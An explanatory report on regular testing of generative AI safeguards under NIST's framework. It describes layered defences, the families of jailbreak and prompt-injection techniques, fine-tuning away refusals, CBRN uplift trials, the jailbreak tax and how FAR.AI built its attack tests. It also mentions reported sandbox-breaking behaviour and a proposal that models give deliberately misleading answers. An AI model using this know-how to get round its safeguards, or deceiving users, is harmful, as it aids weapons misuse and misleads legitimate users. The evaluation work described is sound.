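# Regular testing of generative AI safeguards against circumvention

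## What is being tested, and where the call for regular testing comes from

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code and other content in response to what a user types or uploads. Developers use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a system from giving dangerous help, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or a rule for closing the accounts of people who keep making them. Users find ways around safeguards, often with a jailbreak, an input technique that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Evaluators therefore attack these systems to find out how easily the safeguards fail.

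One official request for regular testing comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government body for measurement and technical standards. Action MS-2.6-007 in the generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, July 2024) reads in full: "Regularly evaluate GAI [generative AI] system vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures." MS stands for Measure, one of the four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) into which NIST divides AI risk management, and 2.6 is the subcategory on safety.

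NIST tags the action with two risks. The first, "CBRN information or capabilities", is the risk that a system makes it easier to learn about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (some writers add explosives and write CBRNE). The second, information security, covers both AI-assisted hacking and attacks on AI systems. NIST does not specify a method, pass mark or interval for the testing.

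The document is also voluntary. NIST wrote it as a companion to its general AI risk framework of January 2023. According to Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, it suggests more than 200 actions across twelve categories of risk. NIST cautions that not every action suits every organisation. A company that trains a model has different things to check from a hospital that licenses one. The document doesn't specify how often to test, but the heading of another subcategory, Govern 1.5, calls on organisations to plan periodic reviews and determine their frequency. Whoever does the testing therefore decides what "regularly" means.

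Several related actions fill in part of what MS-2.6-007 leaves open. NIST asks for plans for "regular adversarial testing" of systems in MP-2.3-005, and for such testing "at a regular cadence" in MS-4.2-001. Adversarial testing means attacking the system as an opponent would. Neither action sets a timetable, and NIST wrote MS-4.2-001 partly to address a different problem, which is attempts to fool the techniques that trace where content came from.

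Other actions tie checks to particular events. Under MS-2.5-006, organisations should regularly review their guardrails (another word for safeguards), especially when a system operates in novel circumstances, and re-examine their original reasons for judging it safe to deploy. For example, a hospital that cleared a chatbot for booking appointments cannot rely on that clearance once patients start asking it about drug doses.

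Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data, is another such event, because it can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. NIST asks organisations to verify that fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls (MS-2.7-008), and to re-evaluate the safety features of fine-tuned models when the negative risk exceeds what the organisation tolerates (MS-2.6-003). The condition in MS-2.6-003 is hard to apply, since an organisation can hardly know that a fine-tuned model exceeds its tolerance before testing it. MS-2.7-008 is the better rule to follow because it has no such condition.

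NIST does not appear to have replaced the 2024 profile. In June 2026 the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still presented it, beside a notice that the parent framework was being revised. In August 2026 the online text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carried a similar notice. The planned changes it lists include removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as the White House ordered in July 2025. MS-2.6-007 concerns none of those subjects, although a new parent framework could still lead NIST to renumber or reword the profile's actions. NIST seems unlikely to abandon the idea of repeated testing. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a "continuous-monitor-and-update" security model for AI.

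### One harmful request and the layers it meets

A commercial chatbot usually has several "safety measures," to use NIST's term. Suppose somebody asks a public chat app for step-by-step help with making a biological weapon. Developers use different measures in different orders, but a well-protected system might handle the request as follows.

Developers use access tiers to set in advance which model and tools each account can use. The public may get a version with strict blocking on biology and hacking, while laboratories that have verified their identity get a less restricted one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, cites an extreme case in which Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release because of cybersecurity concerns.

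The request then reaches an input classifier, which is a type of safety classifier. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens inputs, reasoning or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. It will probably block a plainly worded request for a weapon before the main model receives it. Setting the classifier's threshold is difficult because a lenient classifier lets disguised requests through, while a very sensitive one also blocks legitimate requests, such as a student's question about how a virus infects a cell. Blocking a legitimate request is called a false refusal.

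If this user disguises the request well enough to pass, the main model has to handle it using its refusal training. During training, the developer rewarded the model for declining requests of this kind, which makes a harmful answer unlikely but not impossible. The training works best on requests that resemble the training examples and is less reliable on wordings the developer didn't anticipate.

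If the model does not refuse, a reasoning monitor may still catch the exchange by screening the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer. This helps when the question looks innocent and the dangerous subject appears only in those steps. An output classifier then screens the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can stop it partway. Clever wording of the question does not get past an output classifier unless it also makes the answer look different.

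Account enforcement is slower. The developer's staff and automated tools review usage for accounts that trigger many blocks or keep returning to the same forbidden subject, and they warn, suspend or ban the people behind them. An attacker who needs fifty attempts to find a working jailbreak leaves a record of each attempt. Evaluators often do not face this layer, because a developer that has invited them to attack has good reason not to ban them. Their results may therefore make an attack look easier to sustain than it would be for an ordinary customer.

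Zhang explains such stacks with the common image of layered slices of Swiss cheese, in which a threat that slips through a hole in one slice meets the next. If three layers each let through one harmful request in ten and failed independently, one request in a thousand would get an answer. But the layers don't fail independently, since an odd disguise may defeat the input classifier and the refusal training for the same reason, and attackers look for requests that get past every layer. Evaluators therefore need to attack the whole system to learn how well it holds up, because multiplying the scores of its parts makes it look safer than it is.

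Testers also have to state which deployment configuration of a model they attacked. A deployment configuration is one way a developer offers a model, such as a public app, an interface for programmers (an API) or a programme for vetted users. Each has its own access rules and safeguards, though the model may be the same in all of them. A result from an app with an output classifier does not carry over to an API without one, so testers who report only the model's name have not identified which configuration they tested.

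### Testing the lock and testing the contents

A safeguard evaluation tests how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model despite its safeguards, while a capability evaluation tests how much dangerous help the model could give without them. For a capability evaluation, a developer might switch off the classifiers, train the model not to refuse, and ask it laboratory troubleshooting questions that specialists have also answered. For a safeguard evaluation, the developer would give the public version to a red team (people authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses) and record how long they take to get the same questions answered.

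Safeguard results and capability results can differ in either direction. A weak model that answers every request fails the safeguard evaluation badly, but if someone asks it how to make a poison, it can only give a recipe that does not work. A very capable model may withstand red-teaming for weeks, then become dangerous once someone publishes a working jailbreak.

Zhang reports a comparison that shows how little one can learn about safeguards from a capability score. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge in biology, which laboratory workers pick up by practice. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and the best models on the test came within five points of the estimate for human experts. The two OpenAI models were nearly equal in capability, but anyone could download gpt-oss-120b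 and run it with no filters, while the closed model stayed on OpenAI's servers behind whatever protection the company chose.

A decision to release a model needs both kinds of evidence, because the capability result shows how much protection the model needs and the safeguard result shows whether that protection is there. In action GV-1.2-002, NIST asks for policies to evaluate both "risk-relevant capabilities" and the "robustness of safety measures", before deployment and on an ongoing basis, through internal and external evaluations. This action carries the same two risk tags as MS-2.6-007. Many developers have written a similar logic into their safety policies, which Zhang describes as nested if-then commitments: if a model's measured capabilities cross a threshold, the company applies safeguards it specified beforehand.

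Zhang lists three methods for measuring dangerous capability: automated question sets, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Uplift is how much more able a person is to do something harmful with the AI system than with the tools they already have. A trial might give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets. Red-teaming is used to evaluate both capabilities and safeguards, which is one reason people confuse the two kinds of evaluation. They differ in whether the experts are probing what the model knows or trying to break through its defences.

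Capability evaluations have lately become less reassuring. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic, even after extensive evaluations, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. When a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, the case for release rests mostly on the safeguards, and so on the tests of them. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons the same month that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is plainly true of safeguards, because one working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be circumvented, but if testers find none in a month, other testers might still find one, or the same testers might with more time.

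### What counts as getting past the safeguards

Jailbreaks differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and stops working if the subject changes slightly. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so two announced universal jailbreaks may differ considerably in severity. Reach matters because a serious weapons project raises dozens of questions. Somebody with only narrow jailbreaks would have to find a new one for nearly every step, and would risk losing their account each time.

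Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance. Evaluators can quickly run the same list against many models and compare the results, which makes static attacks useful for regular testing. But developers can train against a known list, and a good score may then reflect little more than that training. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the attempt based on the target's responses. This is closer to what a determined person would do, but it takes more work, and the outcome depends on the attacker's skill and patience. A universal jailbreak can involve both kinds of attack, since a red team may spend weeks developing it adaptively, and once the text is public, other people can paste it in unchanged as a static attack.

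Evaluators often summarise a test as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a grader, either a person or a model, counts as harmful help. If an attack obtains 30 such answers from 200 requests, the rate is 15 per cent. The rate applies only to that attack, that set of requests and that grader, and does not measure how often an untested attack would succeed.

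Circumvention techniques fall into a few broad families. Some change the framing of a request, through role-play, fiction or a false claim of authority. Others change its form, through translation, encoding or the use of images. An attacker can also split a request into harmless-looking parts, lead up to it over a long conversation, or fill the input with examples of a model complying. In automated search, a program tries variations until one works. Another family is prompt injection, which NIST divides into a direct form, where the attacker types the malicious instruction into the system, and an indirect form, where the attacker plants it in data that the system is likely to retrieve later, such as a web page. Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing and getting into a restricted tier with a false or stolen identity are not strictly jailbreaks, because they do not work through the input.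 However, the phrase "circumvention of safety measures" is broad enough to cover both, so an organisation that tests only prompts has covered only part of what NIST asked for.

### When the user holds the model

The discussion of layers so far assumes that the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. That copy has no input and output classifiers, account enforcement or access tiers unless its new owner sets them up. It does keep its refusal training, which is part of the weights, but a user who has the weights can train it away. Zhang adds that malicious users can introduce new harmful capabilities in the same way, without anyone outside seeing them do it.

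A closed developer that learns of a jailbreak can update its filters, revoke access, watch for copycats or shut the service down. Zhang finds that none of these remedies remain after an open release, and calls the release irreversible. Zhang acknowledges that dividing models into "open" and "closed" is crude, since there are many grades of access between a purely internal model and an unrestricted download. Still, the developer loses control when the weights become public, and this changes the testing problem.

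It makes little sense to test an open-weight model only as released. Evaluators have to assume that users will remove any safeguards outside the model, then find out how much skill, data and money it takes to remove the refusals, and what the model can do afterwards. This makes the safeguard evaluation overlap with the capability evaluation, because if a cheap round of fine-tuning removes the refusals, the public will have access to very nearly everything the model can do without safeguards.

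Testing before release also matters far more for an open-weight model than for a closed system. If testers find a flaw in a closed system six months after launch, the developer can repair it by the seventh month. In an open-weight model, the same flaw is in every copy already downloaded, and the developer can only warn people and improve the next model. Regular testing is still as useful as usual for a company that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers behind its own filters, because the company can repair the safeguards on its deployed system. MS-2.6-007 suits such a company as well as it suits a developer.

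Evaluators also need to specify which attackers they are defending against, and Zhang argues that they mostly leave this vague. The thesis proposes that they write down their assumptions about the attacker before testing, under six headings: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. This is clearly important for open weights, where attackers can work offline for as long as they like. A finding that refusals survive an afternoon's tampering by a novice with one rented processor is useful, but it doesn't show that they would survive a funded team with six months to spend. Writing down these assumptions would also improve reports on closed systems, many of which mainly show how long a certain group of people tried.

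Closed and open-weight models also have to be considered together, because open-weight models follow closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that open-weight models lag the closed frontier by six months to a year. Zhang notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report repeated this estimate. If it holds, safeguards on a closed model give protection only for a limited time. A model that anyone can download may be able to give, without filters, the same dangerous help about a year later.

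## Why chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information raises the stakes

Most safeguard failures do damage that people can limit or repair. If a chatbot writes a convincing scam email, some recipients lose money, and a bank may refund them. If it helps someone find a flaw in a program, the program's makers can fix the flaw. Nobody can repair the damage from a weapon that kills hundreds of people, and a contagious pathogen could spread far beyond the people the attacker meant to harm. Most attempts would fail, but that should not reassure developers much, because even a few successes would be a catastrophe.

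A developer that discovers a jailbreak may block it within days, but it cannot recall the answers already given, which users can keep and pass on. A filter that stops 99 per cent of harmful requests would be a good defence against insults, but someone planning a biological attack could send it three hundred differently worded requests and expect about three answers.

Refusing to discuss biology at all would also block beneficial work. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into antidotes and vaccines. Anthropic has nonetheless moved some way towards a ban. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company released one model in two versions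 in November 2026. The widely available version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to another model, Opus 5. Organisations that pass vetting can use the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks stopped harmless requests.

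### What stands in an attacker's way

The label CBRN covers four kinds of weapon that are hard to make for different reasons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), commenting on a draft of NIST's generative AI profile, asked NIST to separate the four domains, rename the risk "CBRN Capabilities" instead of "CBRN Information", or do both. The final profile calls the risk "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and keeps the four domains together.

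The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material. Making it takes industrial plants that few states have, and governments guard the existing stocks, so an attacker without material can't build a weapon even with perfect instructions. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive contamination without a nuclear explosion, also depends on material, but hospitals and factories use radioactive sources every day. Licensing and physical security are mainly what protect those sources.

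Chemical weapons require regulated ingredients, suitable equipment, and the skill to make a toxic agent in quantity and spread it without being poisoned. In biology, know-how is probably scarcer than materials or equipment. An attacker needs only a small starting sample because organisms reproduce, and legitimate laboratories around the world own much of the same equipment. Fewer people have the practical skill to keep organisms alive, notice that an experiment has gone wrong and work out why. On this rough ranking, a model's advice would help an attacker most with biological weapons, less with chemical weapons and least with nuclear weapons.

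Money and scientific training do not guarantee success either. People working on biological risk often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times. Aum was wealthy, had university-trained scientists, and worked for years on biological and chemical weapons. Yet its biological attacks caused no known deaths, and the sarin used in Tokyo was impure, which probably kept the death toll down. The case is partly reassuring, because it shows that a determined and well-funded group can fall far short of its aims. It is also the reason people worry about AI models, because Aum's scientists seem to have lacked someone who could tell them what they were doing wrong.

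### The objection that information is not a weapon

NIST's 2024 profile gave a version of the sceptical case, noting that much of the relevant biological and chemical information is already public and that using it still requires expertise, materials and infrastructure. It cited research in which models offered minimal help beyond what a search engine provides. It concluded that the effect of generative AI will depend on what attackers' main barriers are and how well a model can help overcome them. For example, a jailbroken chatbot is of little help to an attacker who mainly lacks materials.

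This framing is sound, but the evidence behind NIST's answer is old. One study NIST cited, from the US research institute RAND, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts found no significant difference in the viability of the plans (p = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023.

The usual reply to the objection is that models now help with tacit knowledge, which textbooks mostly leave out. Given a description of a failed experiment, a chatbot can suggest what went wrong, while a search engine can only find documents. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions published in 2025, the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

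The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar with its own questions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a model first beat human experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by December 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could do so. The best scored almost 90 per cent higher than the experts, who averaged 44 per cent on the biology questions. In mid-2025 a model also beat experts for the first time on questions that included photographs, such as one of a dish of bacteria. Image questions test tacit knowledge better than written ones, because a novice often doesn't know how to describe what has gone wrong.

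A high score on a troubleshooting test shows that the model gives good advice to an expert who has written a clear question, but a novice may ask the wrong question or fail to recognise a wrong answer.

### What novices manage with a model's help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training but no protocols or coaching, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know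 which group had submitted them.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This gives no sign that the models helped, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, at the success rate seen in the group without LLMs, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

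Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLM access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. LLM access may therefore have had no effect or even been a slight hindrance, but an improvement of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely. This estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

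The study's other measurements also suggest that LLMs helped modestly. The LLM group got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. It struggled most with assembling DNA, where the models often recommended incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single LLM, and the heaviest LLM users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

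The models in this trial had no safety classifiers switched on, so the result is roughly what a novice might have gained after getting past those classifiers in mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40 per cent of those with access to them never uploaded an image. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

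*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied purely digital work and found a much larger effect. (This Zhang did not write the Tsinghua thesis.) The researchers came from Scale AI (a data and testing company), the biosecurity group SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without LLMs. The other 47, who could program, each worked either only with LLMs or only without them.

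LLM access raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is closer to three and a half. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored 27.7 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for novices without them and 22.2 per cent for experts who had only the internet and much less time. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the help available.

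LLMs made no clear difference on only one task set, a long virology design problem for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The group without LLMs scored slightly higher (58 against 53 per cent). Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of the models' advantage, which would mean that much of the models' usual value lies in finding the right literature. Errors in the task instructions and some refusals make the comparison less reliable.

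In the same study, 89.6 per cent of the participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom got in the way of ordinary users doing advanced biology. The researchers take it as evidence that the safeguards hardly work, but that reading is too strong, because someone who doesn't mention an obstacle may still have met one, and many of the questions were ordinary biology that a safeguard should allow.

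AISI reports results that fall between the two studies. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. This conflicts with what Hong and colleagues found about heavy users. The larger, published trial is the better guide on this point, because AISI published no figures for its claim and keener participants may both ask more questions and work harder.

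These studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Models helped novices a great deal with answering questions and writing plans, but only a little, if at all, with hands-on work. All of the trials with detailed results used models from mid-2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the reassuring finding about hands-on work is the one most likely to be out of date.

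Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told The Irish Times that nobody can test the danger end to end, because researchers can't ask a volunteer to build a bioweapon. In the same article, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists don't agree on how much risk AI poses in biology. Still, Anthropic has blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

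### Amazon's test across all four domains

Nearly all of this research concerns biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), published by Amazon, is a rare comparison of all four domains. The researchers first defined the imagined attacker, the kind of attack that counts, and how much a plan must improve for them to call the uplift "material". They then tested an unnamed model before its release.

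The researchers recruited 527 people with limited knowledge of the relevant science. In biology, for example, participants needed at least one college course in the field but could not have finished a degree in it. In each domain, one group planned an attack with only a search engine, and another used the model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This let the researchers measure the model's help in creating a plan separately from its help in improving one. Experts in the science and in terrorist operations scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

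Amazon counts uplift as material only if at least one score rises by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised plans. The researchers also asked whether the model's instruction reached expert level, estimated how likely the plans were to succeed, and compared those estimates with how often real attempts had succeeded.

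| Domain | Material uplift | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 11% (above threshold) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (above threshold) | 21% (above threshold) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | Not assessed |

Only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational parts of existing plans, such as avoiding detection, but not the science. The nuclear scenario involved acquiring material and smuggling it across a border, so it did not test whether a model could help someone build a bomb.

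Biology showed the least uplift, which is surprising because much of an attacker's difficulty there seems to lie in know-how. One possible reason is that the experts graded written plans, so the test left out the stage of carrying them out, when a novice would most need troubleshooting advice. Another is the strict rule that an improvement had to be statistically significant in both comparisons. With roughly 45 people in each group, a moderate improvement could easily fail to meet it. The finding of uplift in the radiological domain is therefore more informative than the lack of such a finding elsewhere.

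Amazon responded by training the model on examples of the problem and updating its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they repeated the test. The retest was closer to a safeguard evaluation than the original test, because training a model to withhold help probably leaves much of its knowledge in place. If someone later gets past the new training and the filter, the uplift Amazon first measured may well return, so a company in this position has a particular reason to keep attacking its own safeguards after release.

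### The thresholds companies use

Companies use capability thresholds to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices (people with basic relevant training) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first applied the label to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help novices that much. It treated GPT-5 the same way a month later. GPT-5's stronger successors presumably belong in the same category.

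Anthropic has two thresholds. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons, so it is close to OpenAI's High. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which could do far more damage than known ones. Anthropic updated the definition of CB-2 in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The company assumes its leading models have reached CB-1 and protects them accordingly. It does not consider Mythos 5.2, its most capable release, to have reached CB-2.

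The evidence for that second judgement is fairly thin. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which experts used the model on two research scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed it. The criticism is fair, because without a threshold fixed in advance, a company can watch the scores rise from one model to the next and decide each time that they are not yet high enough.

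Crossing a threshold such as High or CB-1 makes a bypass of a model's safeguards much more serious, but it doesn't mean that just any novice could use the model to make a weapon. The trials with novices give little reason to think the models of mid-2025 were that powerful.

### Whether a jailbroken model still gives good answers

A bypass is also more serious if the model still answers well afterwards. Many jailbreaks bury a request in odd instructions or disguise it with an encoding, which may cause the model to make more mistakes. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. A large loss would give defenders some protection even after their safeguards failed.

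Early results were encouraging for defenders. For *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), researchers trained models to refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and checked whether their answers were right. Some jailbreaks cut accuracy by as much as 91 per cent, although one did not reduce it. The loss of accuracy was no smaller in larger versions of Llama 3.1, the model family tested, and jailbreaks that led models to answer more questions did not consistently produce more or less accurate answers.

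Newer models have largely lost this accidental protection. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Outside specialists had developed many of the jailbreaks against real safeguards. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models tested, lost 33.1 per cent of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent when it reasoned at full length. The weaker models often failed because they could not decode disguised questions, which the stronger ones decoded easily. The Llama models of the 2025 study may all have been too weak to show this trend.

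The attack that should worry developers most reduced accuracy by less than the average. An automated search produced jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's classifiers at least 92 per cent of the time in a small test and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 per cent. The researchers work for Anthropic, which had reason to prefer the opposite result, and they recommend that developers not rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. A few months earlier, AISI similarly reported that its testers' universal jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as that from a comparable model with no safeguards.

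Jailbreaks still make models somewhat less capable. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that require several steps of reasoning than on those that require only recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task, where the model had to act as well as answer, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40 per cent. The study also used multiple-choice questions about harmless science as a stand-in for dangerous requests, and picking the right option is easier than writing a complete and correct protocol. The small losses measured on these questions might therefore understate the loss on a real weapons project, which would involve many dependent steps.

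Testers can't assume they know how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers, if at all, so they have to check whether the answers are accurate. Unless the grader checks the content, an attack success rate counts a correct procedure the same as a confident one with a mistake that makes it fail. Suppose one attack gets answers to 90 of 100 harmful requests but only 20 of them are accurate, while another gets 40 answers and 38 are accurate. The first attack has the higher success rate if the grader counts every answer, but the second produces nearly twice as many accurate answers.

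Inaccurate answers can also hinder novices more than experts, because an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask again, while a novice may spend weeks following it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers could deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to try another route. A developer that adopted this idea would risk misleading legitimate scientists, which seems a serious drawback. Evaluators also could not judge its safeguards by counting refusals, since a model that appeared to comply with every request might be giving no real help.

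## How a single test is built and scored

Most safeguard tests follow the same steps. Testers choose a set of harmful requests, apply an attack to each one, send the modified requests to the system and collect its answers. A grader then judges each answer, and the testers compute the attack success rate. Every step involves choices, so two careful teams can test the same system and report very different rates.

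In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tried 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on the leading models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in unusual detail, which makes it a good example of how testers make these choices.

### Choosing the requests

Some requests are harmful only because of the purpose the user states. Timm and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get a gun in order to shoot a crowd. Without the stated purpose, this is a question many people have lawful reasons to ask. A model that refuses the full request has not stopped the attacker, who can leave out the purpose and ask again. If a jailbreak works by hiding the purpose, and the model then answers an innocent question, it is also unclear whether any safeguard failed.

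Other requests are harmful because of the information they ask for. A procedure for making a drug-resistant bacterium even harder to treat has hardly any legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. Rewording the request doesn't make it harmless, because a full answer would still contain the same procedure.

FAR.AI built one set of each kind. Each contains 180 requests, 36 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (counted as one), explosives, and cyberattacks. The requests in Propensity make their harmful intent plain, while those in DeepHarm ask for specific technical content without mentioning a purpose.

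To build DeepHarm, the researchers divided each domain into six subjects and wrote two example requests for each subject. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, then generated 15 candidate requests per subject and removed filler, stated intent and any wording that suggested a legitimate use. Three other open-weight models rated the candidates, because closed models often refused to. The researchers settled disagreements by hand and kept six requests per subject.

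Specialists from two outside companies then reviewed the requests, with two specialists assigned to each request. They rated whether the request made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual use (information with both legitimate and harmful applications), and whether someone could make it sound benign without changing its substance. The researchers revised the requests that failed. They adapted Propensity partly from an earlier collection and did not have specialists review it because they considered its requests less technical and more obviously harmful.

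The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other domains, because industry and teaching use many of the same materials and procedures. Some of the "harmful" answers in those two domains may therefore have legitimate uses. FAR.AI reduces this problem by calling a jailbreak universal only if it succeeds on at least 75 per cent of a domain's requests, or 54 of the 72 across both sets. A jailbreak that succeeded on every request in one set would still have to succeed on at least half of the other.

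The researchers also sent each request ten times, with no jailbreak, to the newest model from each company. At least one of the ten tries obtained harmful help in 17 of the 720 request-model pairs for DeepHarm, and in none of the 720 pairs for Propensity. This fits the idea that models refuse more readily when the user states a bad purpose, but it is weak evidence about models in general because 15 of the 17 cases came from one model.

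### Applying the attack and collecting the answers

An attack works like a template into which the testers insert each request. Running 1,500 templates on all 360 requests would produce 540,000 answers per model, which FAR.AI considered too expensive. It therefore tried each template on eight requests per domain and dropped it from that domain if it succeeded on fewer than four. The remaining templates had to succeed on half of another 24 requests before FAR.AI ran them on all 72 in the domain.

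This screening screens out few universal jailbreaks. A template with a 75 per cent chance of success on each request would pass the first screen about 97 per cent of the time. But a template that worked on only a few requests, even very dangerous ones, would usually fail that screen, so the method is poor at finding narrow jailbreaks.

Testers also have to fix the system's settings and report them. Timm and colleagues ran every test through the companies' APIs and set most models to high reasoning levels, which generally make a model harder to jailbreak. They also limited answer length. A limit that is too low can cut off an answer before it reaches the harmful part, which makes the model look safer than it is. The researchers found possible cut-offs in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases.

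### Grading the answers

A grader can't rely on how an answer begins. FAR.AI warned the people labelling answers that a model may apologise and then supply the dangerous details, or agree to help and then say nothing useful. To count as a success for the attacker, an answer also has to serve the attacker's goal. FAR.AI counts an attack as a failure if the attacker asks for one kind of malicious program and gets another, even though the answer is harmful.

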